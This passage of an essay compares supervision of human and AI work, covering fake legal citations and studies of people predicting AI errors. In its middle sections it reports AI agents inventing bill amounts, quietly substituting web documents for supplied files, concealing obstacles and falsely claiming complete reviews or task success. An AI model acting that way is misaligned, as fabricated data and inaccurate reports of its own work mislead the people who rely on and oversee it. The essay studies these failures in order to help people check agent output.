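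In three of these four cases, a good reputation led people to check less. The Arizona owner relied on a credentialed specialist, the California lawyer on an associate he had trained, and Lacey's lawyers on a colleague they had respected for years. Four failures can't show that experience is a useless cue for this kind of error. Experienced lawyers may well file far fewer false citations than new ones, even though some experienced lawyers would still end up in front of a judge. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many filings each made.

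A good record is evidence about the process that produced it. The managing lawyer could judge from seven years of sound briefs how well his associate did research with her existing methods. Once she started using a new tool, the record was weaker evidence about her citations, unless she checked the tool's output. It was still good evidence about her judgment in court and her knowledge of the client's case, so he had reason to check her citations more closely than before, but not to distrust her in general.

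The change of method itself would have been a more useful cue. In the State Farm case, a note at the top of the outline reading "I drafted this with AI" would have alerted the other lawyers to the need to check every citation, and the special master criticized the lawyer for sending it without such a warning. But this cue, like an auditor's doubts, depends on disclosure. When an agent works alone, as in the comparison in the next section, the supervisor at least knows where the work came from, though she has no colleague to ask how it was done.

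### Signs in the text

The invented cases in the Arizona brief had ordinary names, dates and docket numbers, and the docket numbers ended in the initials of real judges on that court. A reader who checked only the form of the citations would have approved all of them.

Many of the false citations also supported statements that were roughly right. The Arizona brief contained an invented quotation from a decision about fibromyalgia, but its general description of the decision was correct. The special master in the State Farm case noted that the false citations there were not far off on the law. According to *Ader v. Ader*, another New York decision, quoted in Kevins, judges and opposing lawyers often have no reason to doubt that a fake case is real when it supports an uncontroversial statement of law.

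This makes expertise less protective than it seems. A supervisor who knows the field reads a sentence, agrees that it is the law, and moves on. Someone who knew less might have had to open the case to find out. The supervising attorney in Arizona praised the arguments, and perhaps they deserved it, but she couldn't tell from her knowledge of Social Security law whether the authorities cited for them were real.

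The three invented cases in the Arizona court's list were the only trial-court rulings the brief cited, and each was identified by a Westlaw number. The brief's 16 citations of appeals-court decisions all led to real cases. A supervisor who checked the trial-court rulings first would have found a fabrication on the first attempt.

The invented case in *Hill v. Workday* was of the same kind. But the invented cases in the New York filing and the State Farm brief were cited as published appeals decisions, so a supervisor who had learned the rule from the Arizona brief would have checked the wrong citations. Only two of the four filings fit the pattern, so it isn't yet a reliable cue.

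The special master's method has more to recommend it. He looked up decisions because they seemed to matter to the argument. One of the two he couldn't verify was an invented case, quoted as saying that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. The lawsuit was about State Farm's alleged bad faith, so the quotation strongly supported Lacey's side. Fabricated authorities may fit an argument better than real ones do, since a real judge was deciding some other dispute, but one example doesn't establish that. Even if the citations an argument depends on are no more likely to be false than others, they do the most damage when they are, which is reason enough to check them first.

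### How common the problem is

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court orders about AI-hallucinated content. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) reported that he had identified 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States as of February 18, 2026. The court saw no sign that the problem was abating, and judges have issued more orders since. *Arizona Attorney Hit With Formal Reprimand For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge reprimanded a lawyer in August 2026 after finding AI-generated errors in four of her filings.

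Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so 239 cases could represent a high rate of failure or a very low one. The count also includes only the faults that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. The government's lawyers missed the invented cases in Arizona, and if the judge had missed them too, the brief would not be in any database. Successful checks are also missing, because a supervisor who finds a fake case before filing deletes it, so the database can't show how often spot-checks work.

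Judges sometimes read more into the number of cases than it supports. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal court in Alabama reasoned that fines and public reprimands must be poor deterrents, because otherwise there would not be so many cases to cite. The federal district court in Arizona agreed. But if AI-assisted filings tripled while reported cases doubled, the rate would have fallen by a third, and the fines might have contributed to that.

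Some of the cases may not involve AI. The Arizona court made no finding on whether anyone had used AI. The contractor hadn't admitted to using it, and the firm's table described the three nonexistent cases only as likely fabricated by AI. Among the four cases here, AI is the undisputed source of the invented citations only in the California lawsuits against Workday and State Farm.

Lawyers and litigants cited nonexistent law before AI tools were available. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refers to a 1988 decision in which an appeals court upheld sanctions partly for citing nonexistent rules of law, and to a plaintiff in 2021 who relied on a nonexistent code section. A supervisor who stopped her staff from using AI would still need to check their citations.

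### Checking every citation

Courts don't accept spot-checks of citations, however well designed. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist. A California appeals court went further in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), saying that no filing should contain a citation that the lawyer responsible for it has not personally read and verified. The US Supreme Court had already held in 1989 that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot leave this judgment to a trusted subordinate.

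This standard is practical because a brief contains few citations. If it takes ten minutes to open a case and compare it with the sentence it supports, checking all 27 citations in the State Farm brief would take four and a half hours, so a lawyer would save only a few hours by sampling. The manager with 500 invoices has to sample because checking them all at the same pace would take 83 hours.

The Arizona firm adopted roughly this standard afterward. It told the court that brief writers would have to provide research logs and that supervising attorneys would check each citation. It also introduced an AI policy and stopped working with the contractor. The California firm told its court that it now runs citations through checking software and that its staff read each cited case. It also added weekly training sessions. The New York firm held additional training on the AI section of its employee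 handbook.

Judges elsewhere have ordered similar measures. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania case with at least eight false citations. One lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid provider, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

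Training and policies are probably the weakest of these remedies, because the lawyers in all four cases already had some form of them. The Arizona firm had passed on a court's warning about AI, and the New York handbook regulated its use. The California firm had trained its staff before they started using the research tool. One of Lacey's two firms blocked its lawyers from legal AI tools until they had completed training, but the AI-generated research reached them by email from the other firm. Warnings may have worked at many firms that never had to explain themselves to a judge, but they don't replace a check.

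The judge in *Hill v. Workday* was still somewhat concerned that the managing lawyer had described a good deal of training but no specific procedure for checking citations himself. The judge in Arizona observed that a review policy works only if people follow it.

Software can do part of the checking, and it avoids the lapses of attention that people have when working through a long list. A program that only confirms that each cited case exists would have caught the three invented cases in the Arizona brief, but it would have missed the faults in 9 to 11 of the other 16 citations. Such a program could make matters worse if the supervisor took its clean report to mean that the quotations and legal points were also correct.

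A research log works differently because it records part of the trajectory, the steps that led to the brief. The California judge's standing order already required lawyers who use AI to keep similar records, such as their prompts, to prove they had used it properly. If a log lists the cases the writer opened, a supervisor can compare it with the brief and first check any cited case that isn't in the log. A missing entry is a cue about the individual citation, so it doesn't depend on the writer's reputation.

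A reviewer can trust a search history more if the database records it automatically, because that kind of record is hard to fake. If the writer types up a list afterwards, the reviewer has only her word for it, and she could have the same AI tool produce it. Even a genuine history shows only that the writer opened the case, and most of the faults in the Arizona brief concerned cases that exist.

The log mainly saves time when a supervisor checks citations. She can expose a false one by comparing the brief with a legal database, without knowing how the brief was written. The agent's shortcut in the fruit-fly analysis, by contrast, was visible only in the steps it took.

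## Human workers and AI agents given the same sixteen office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people with AI directly, which the court cases don't allow. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, gave people and AI agents the same 16 office tasks, recorded how each worked, and scored the results with programs that checked for the right answer.

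### Recording and matching the work

The tasks included matching invoices, analyzing bills, writing a quarterly report and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers who had relevant education and worked in the field, for a total of 48 human attempts. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI tools. Four agent set-ups also did each task once, which gave 64 agent attempts. The set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on GPT-4o and, separately, on Claude Sonnet 4.

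Human trajectories averaged 981 actions and agent trajectories 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action. To make them comparable, the researchers cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for instance from a browser to a code editor. A language model joined neighboring pieces that belonged together and described the goal of each resulting step in plain words. A model then paired the steps of one worker with those of another, and people corrected the pairs.

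Wang and colleagues report that humans and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. That figure seems to describe only the pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. In their appendix, the overlap is about 84% for those pairs and 74.6% for all human-agent pairs.

Two steps match if they have the same goal, whether or not both workers achieved it. When the researchers checked the quality of the step labels, they accepted any step whose actions tried to make progress toward its goal. An agent that makes up amounts in a step labeled "extracting data from bills" could therefore match a person who reads the amounts from the bills.

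The resemblance was also weaker at the next level of detail, where agents shared 34.9% of their steps with people who wrote programs for the job and 7.1% with people who didn't, because the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even logos. A supervisor who recognizes the plan shouldn't assume she knows how the agent carried it out.

### Scores and speed

The checking programs gave credit at several points within each task, so a worker could earn part of the score for unfinished work.

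| Skill | People | Agents, average | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

Wang and colleagues state that the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. These figures are percentage points, allowing for rounding. The strongest agent scored 53.0% overall and the weakest 34.5%, which is 32 and 50 points below the human average. Relative to that average, the agents' scores were 37% to 59% lower.

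People lost more than a quarter of the credit on computation and administration tasks, the category that includes invoices, and the best agent's score was close to theirs. A manager can't assume that human bookkeeping is the safe option. But the paper describes the agents' failures in much more detail than the humans', so we can't tell from it how often people fail in the same ways.

In data analysis, the agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of cases. The researchers attributed these errors to false assumptions, such as grouping entries by date when the instructions didn't ask for it. A manager who compared individual entries with their sources would find them all correct, and would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

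On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. At that rate, a job that takes a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes, so a manager could spend up to 53 minutes checking the work before delegation took longer than doing it by hand. But workers who left a whole task to AI tools were 17.7% slower than those who used none, partly because they had to check and repair the results. The paper's percentages imply only about three such workers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

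### The invented bill amounts

One task required reading images of bills and entering the data in a spreadsheet, which the human workers found trivial. One agent failed to extract the data, made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file. It didn't mention the problem in the reasoning it displayed while working.

A glance at the finished file would not have exposed the invented amounts. The cells were full and the amounts looked plausible, like the invented citations in the Arizona brief. *MBABench* (2026), a test of agents on finance spreadsheets, found cruder faults that a glance does catch, such as occasional blank tabs and numbers typed in where a formula belonged. But a bookkeeper also types in amounts when copying them from a bill, so an invented amount looks the same as a real one.

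If the agent invented all the amounts, a supervisor who compared a single bill with the file would have found a mismatch, unless that invented amount happened to be right. This spot-check works because it compares the result with its source and because the fault affects every item.

The fault is harder to find if the agent can read most of the documents. Suppose that 10 of the manager's 500 invoices are photographs, and the agent invents the amounts for those 10. If she compares 50 random invoices with the originals, she has about a 65% chance of including at least one photograph. If she starts with the photographs, she finds the fault on the first one. She can see the format of a source document before the agent starts, and this cue has nothing to do with tiredness or experience.

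She could also have found the fault in the trajectory, which shows the agent making up the entries and exporting them. But reading it takes longer than opening a bill, and she would have to understand the code.

One of the human workers also tried to extract the data from the bills with software, saw that it read them badly, and gave up. This worker failed too, but the supervisor would know about it.

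The agent may have been more capable than its first attempt suggested. When the researchers told it how a person had done the job, it opened the bills one by one, extracted the data and completed the task correctly. This is only one example, but it suggests that a manager can prevent some fabrication by prescribing the steps.

### The substituted company reports

Another agent had to write a report from 10-Ks, the annual reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The user had supplied the files, but the agent had trouble extracting numbers from a PDF and switched to searching the web for 10-Ks.

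The finished report would have looked normal. Comparing its figures with the supplied files would have exposed a wrong year or company, but if the agent had found copies of the same filings, every number would have matched. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the web search may only have wasted time. Only the trajectory was certain to show the substitution, since a web search is a distinct action that a supervisor can spot without reading code.

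Whether the manager needs to know depends on what she will delegate next, as it did with the fruit-fly shortcut. Public filings have copies on the web, but her company's unpublished accounts don't, so an agent that can't open the accounts may use something else that looks similar.

She could ask for the source of every figure. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) argues that each claim an agent makes needs a "receipt", a pointer to the specific evidence behind it. A file name and page number beside each amount would make the comparison quicker, and a web address in that column would reveal the switch. The agent could also invent receipts, so she would still have to open some of the cited sources.

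### Summaries that repeat the instructions

A manager with no time to read an agent's full trajectory might read a summary of the steps. Wang and colleagues hoped such summaries would let people step in before an agent fabricated anything, but found this hard because agents rarely stated their deviations. The step labels often only restated the user's request. One label was "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", although the agent had made up five entries and exported them to Excel.

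Even the researchers didn't have full records for the commercial products. They had to infer what ChatGPT Agent and Manus did from the displayed reasoning and screenshots. A customer of such a product may have only the agent's own account of its work.

Using another AI model to read the trajectory doesn't reliably solve this. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave customer-service trajectories to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best combination of model and instructions distinguished agents' false reports of success from real successes with an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The judging models relied on confident closing messages, which the false reports also had. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

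### How often agents conceal a failure

Wang and colleagues give the bills and the 10-Ks as examples of fabrication but don't report how often it happened. Any rate would have been rough, because each agent did each of the 16 tasks only once. The agents also date from mid-2025.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured the behavior directly by making tasks impossible. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, irrelevant files or documents that didn't exist, and counted how often the agent disclosed the problem. Some of the conditions closely resemble the two failures above:

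| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | Gave an answer anyway | 62.5% |
| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is in the folder | Used the similar file | 53.6% |
| The document to download doesn't exist | Wrote a fake one and saved it | 45.0% |

These rates are for agents that have hit an obstacle, so the rate in ordinary work depends on how often agents hit one. If an agent couldn't open 4% of the manager's invoices and concealed this 62.5% of the time, it would give answers with no source for 2.5% of the batch.

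GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, never passed off a fake document as real in the last condition, because it labeled its substitutes as synthetic. It still concealed an unreadable file 62.5% of the time.

The wording of the request greatly affected how often the agents concealed problems. Many tasks required a strict answer format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A manager who asks only for a completed table may be leaving the agent no place to report a problem, and she could easily add a column for "could not read". Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still concealed the problem in 25–50% of cases.

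### Newer agents

Anthropic has since described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But a model that invents fewer facts about the world can still misreport its own work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents overclaim when reporting their work. They asked agents running on 12 models, including Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. One job was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and another was to check a billing service for security problems. Nothing was broken, and the files were short enough for every model to process. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file.

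The agent failed to cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48 of its 100 runs. Across all the models, a claim of full coverage would have been true only 47% of the time, even if every agent that covered all the files had said so.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted to a partial review missed 76.8%. An admission is therefore a good cue that defects were missed, but fewer than one in five incomplete reviews included one.

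These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers designed large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may bias the results against that family of models.

Spot-checking the finished review would not have helped much. A manager who checks each problem on the agent's list learns whether those problems are real, but not whether the list leaves any out. To find missing problems, she would have to start from the source files and see whether the list includes what they contain. A program could more quickly compare the file names with a log of the agent's actions, but the log would show only which files the agent opened.

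The same kind of omission occurs in spreadsheets. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave current agents 70 requests from professionals about real or realistic workbooks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, and the median model in 19.3%. The professionals based their requests on jobs where AI models had failed them, so these rates aren't typical. One agent, asked to list the tenancies whose rent could change, left out three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. The early-termination clauses were on a separate tab. A supervisor who checked only the tenancies on the list would not have noticed the missing three.

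Garre and colleagues don't report how often agents invented figures, so we can't tell from their results whether the behavior in the bill case has become rarer. The closest recent parallels come from scientific work. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that couldn't download climate data and instead put random numbers in variables named as if they held model output. The developers now run a program that searches the agent's code for this pattern and stops it. In *PRBench* (2026), agents that had to reproduce physics papers ran into errors and then generated data files from rough approximations or typed-in values. This was hard to detect from the final files alone.

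False reports of completion are better documented. In Advani's customer-service tests, which used models from around the end of 2025, 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks ended with the agent claiming to have done what the customer wanted. If all the successful runs also ended with such a claim, about 12% of the claims were false. Checking the booking or refund in the database would have exposed every false claim. In telephone support, only 3% of failures ended with such a claim, perhaps because the simulated customer could check whether the service worked.

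User complaints fit the same pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that people had described online and found that agents had misreported their own actions in 10.3% of them. One user later found that the agent had never updated one of 15 files it had reported as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that the most common subtype of false claims about success was overstating how much of the work was complete.

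### A possible cause

Wang and colleagues suggest that training may accidentally reinforce fabrication, though they didn't test this. If developers reward a model whenever it produces an output, without checking the steps or the quality, a spreadsheet of invented amounts earns the same reward as a correct one.

Smyth and colleagues similarly suggest, also without a test, that a report that admits gaps may get a lower rating than one that claims to be complete. Their one piece of support is that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. We can't tell whether the training failed or helped a little, because we don't know what the rate would have been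 without it.

If the explanation is right, a manager should expect fabrication where an agent got stuck, and she can often guess where, such as at a scanned page, a locked file or a website that needs a password. Guo and colleagues' results support this, but they tested only tasks with an obstacle. Advani found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents finished after little exploration, and in Smyth and colleagues' reviews the only obstacle was the amount of reading. So it makes sense to check the likely sticking points first, but the other items may also contain false claims.

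Forcing an agent to test its work before it can finish looks more promising than asking it to be honest. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents drew parts in computer-aided design software and reported that they were done in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts, the file opened normally but the part failed at least one requirement. Under two versions of enforced checking, such cases fell to 5 and 4 out of 156. A program can measure a drawn part against its specification, but it can verify an amount from a bill only if someone or something reads the bill correctly. Agents also sometimes learn to game such tests when they write software.

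## Experiments on how people predict AI mistakes

A manager who can't check everything has to predict where the agent will go wrong. People predict each other's mistakes all the time, and they readily apply two of the same inferences to AI. One is that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind, so the manager checks the long statement in three currencies and skips the one-line receipt. The other is that someone who sounds sure is probably right, so she skips any item the agent reports without a caveat.

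Most experiments on these inferences used models from 2024 or earlier, which answered single questions rather than carrying out long jobs. The findings about human judgment should last longer than the models' scores, which are already out of date, though people's expectations may shift as they get used to newer systems.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use what they have seen of a model to predict how it will do on questions they haven't tried. They call this the human generalization function. It takes a new question and an earlier one that the person has seen the model answer, and gives the person's belief that the model will get the new question right.

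To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles meant to be hard for models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. People were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

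Vafa and colleagues use a calculus example to show how people can mispredict a model's mistakes. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users who try the weaker model give it only arithmetic, but users who see the stronger one solve a multivariable problem assume it can do single-variable calculus too.

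Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model then answers 100 questions, all correctly. The stronger model answers 300 and gets 100 wrong, even though it does at least as well as the weaker one on every question.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared people's expectations, as estimated by their trained predictor, with the answers of eight models from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. Let b be the chance of success that a person expects. Each question then contributes:

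b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters, and the researchers divide the total by the highest possible score. An α of 1 fits a user who relies on the model whenever she is at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 fits one who wants to be 99% sure. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The researchers conclude that people who have seen a large model do well become too optimistic about what else it can do.

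The gap at the strict end is small, since the best model there, Alpaca, scored only 0.392. Each figure is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is more striking how low all the scores are. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 50% every time would score 0.5 at any threshold, but no model scored above 0.41 at thresholds of 90% or higher. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and a score of 0.38 means people gave the model about a 62% chance of getting those right. Being pessimistic about every question would also raise the score, so it measures how optimistic people were about the questions the model got wrong, not how well they could have picked out those questions.

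Some of the failures were on questions almost the same as ones the model had answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions three friends held in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

### Projecting human difficulty

It makes sense to judge a person's ability by the difficulty of the tasks they get wrong. Suppose a good bookkeeper gets a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and a poor one 10%, while on a difficult consolidation they fail 50% and 80% of the time. The poor bookkeeper is ten times as likely to get the sum wrong but only 1.6 times as likely to fail the consolidation, so a mistake on easy work is stronger evidence of low ability. This reasoning holds only if both workers find the same tasks hard.

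Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply it to AI as well, and they call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task for an AI is:

λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

If λ is 1, the person judges how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people. If λ is 0, she correctly judges how hard it is for the AI.

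They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. It failed roughly one problem in five, regardless of how hard the problem was for people.

Participants, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. The 911 people who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it. But the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted human answers gave estimates that fell by almost the same amount as those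 for ChatGPT, so the smaller drop could also reflect a higher opinion of ChatGPT's mathematical ability.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right, but they could not tell which problems it would get wrong. A supervisor with the same beliefs would check the hardest problems and find no more mistakes per hour than by checking at random. She would skip the easiest problems, expecting about one answer in ten to be wrong, when the true figure was about twice that. In 43% of their predictions, participants gave ChatGPT exactly a 100% chance, and a supervisor who was that certain would have no reason to check the answer.

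Seeing a single result changed these beliefs as the theory predicts. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on a very hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one.

The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that humans have vetted, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. Each of 905 current or expectant parents saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. One group saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that a person might also have made, while the other group saw stranger ones. For example, when a user asked which car seat to buy, the humanlike wrong answer explained where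 to install a car seat, and the stranger one discussed brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless.

The parents' belief that Dewey would answer a question correctly fell 80% more after the strange failures. Of the parents who saw these failures, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second, though that is only about 6 people compared with 15.

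Trusting an agent too much could do more harm in supervision than trusting it too little. The advice on installing a car seat was just as useless, but it reduced trust less. If an agent's errors happen to look like ordinary human slips, a supervisor may check it less than they should given its error rate.

### Expecting even ability

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect an AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

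In one experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of the workers then learned the true scores. The researchers had matched the partners so that the AI was about as accurate as the people on each topic.

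Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to infer what abilities workers attributed to their partner from the scores they believed the partner had earned. Educational testers use this theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, a score depends on ability minus difficulty. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted best for both human and AI partners, so people do notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected skill at one topic to extend to the others much more for an AI than for a person.

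A manager with this expectation might check only the dollar invoices and assume the euro ones are equally good. With a human bookkeeper, she would be more likely to wonder whether he had worked with euros before.

The workers' expectation was wrong in this experiment partly because of how the researchers built the "AI system". They combined variants of two kinds of language model, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, choosing them separately for each topic to match the human scores. The result shows that people expect even ability and are slow to give up that expectation, but it can't show how even any single model's ability is.

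### Mistakes on easy tasks

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should lose more trust in an AI that fails at an easy task than in one that fails at a hard task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults, using preregistered hypotheses.

Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. The researchers induced the errors, so the results don't depend on how good any particular model is.

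Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each successful one. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. A person who cares only about her average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success. Her bid therefore measures how willing she is to rely on the tool.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams on which the errors occurred made no significant difference. Bids averaged 23 cents when the diagrams were easy and 25 when they were hard, a gap of about 1 cent before rounding. Errors on easy diagrams also did not matter more when there were several of them.

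Difficulty did affect two other measures. Participants' general expectations of how much AI would help them fell further after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, but it remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

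Anthis and colleagues' result conflicts with projection less than it first appears to. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered beliefs by only about 5 points more than a hard one, which would be worth about 2.5 cents in a bid for a 50-cent reward. The margin of error in Anthis and colleagues' experiment runs from about 1 cent in the opposite direction to 3 cents in the same direction, so their result is consistent with an effect of that size, though a large one is unlikely.

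The average bid also can't show whether people relied on the tool for the right diagrams. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones without changing her average. That shift is what matters for a supervisor, because she has to decide which items to check.

The researchers suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator multiplies far better than any human and can't hold a conversation, but people readily rely on it because they know what it is for. The pattern in the experiment was fairly easy to see because the diagrams came in order of difficulty. An agent's errors may depend on something much harder to notice, such as an unusual character in a file name.

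### How sure an answer sounds

A language model's written answer has no "um" to signal doubt, so readers have to go by its wording.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. Across both experiments, 301 participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They couldn't see the model's probability, which users don't normally see either, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions.

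On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. Readers' ratings were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

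Suppose 10 of the manager's 500 invoices contain a fault, and she checks the 50 that seem least certain. If the ratings of sound and faulty invoices follow bell curves of equal width, she would find between one and two of the ten faults with a reader's 59%, and between three and four with the model's 75%. A random sample of 50 would contain one on average. The wording of an answer is therefore a weak cue, and the model's probabilities are a more useful one.

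In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor should therefore be wary when a thorough-looking note beside an invoice reassures her.

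An explanation may help more if the reader can check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved 30 mazes with an AI that was wrong on six, and some people also saw the AI's path highlighted. The highlighting didn't reduce overreliance on easy and medium mazes. The researchers concluded that explanations are more likely to help on tasks that people find hard, presumably because following a highlighted path saves more work on a hard maze. Similarly, a reader can check an amount more easily with a file name and page number than with a paragraph of reasoning.

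Readers did respond to expressions of doubt, giving much lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched the probabilities it assigned to its answers, by keeping only the judgments in which the two agreed. In those judgments, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

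However, the participants' own answers didn't become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's accuracy on those questions was 39%. The manager is better off because she only needs to decide which invoice to open, and can then read the right amount from it.

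The experiment also shows that such phrases mean little by themselves. The models wrote "I am not sure" because the researchers had told them to, regardless of the probability they assigned to the answer. A manager who instructs an agent to sound cautious may get a caveat on every invoice and learn nothing about which invoices are wrong.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

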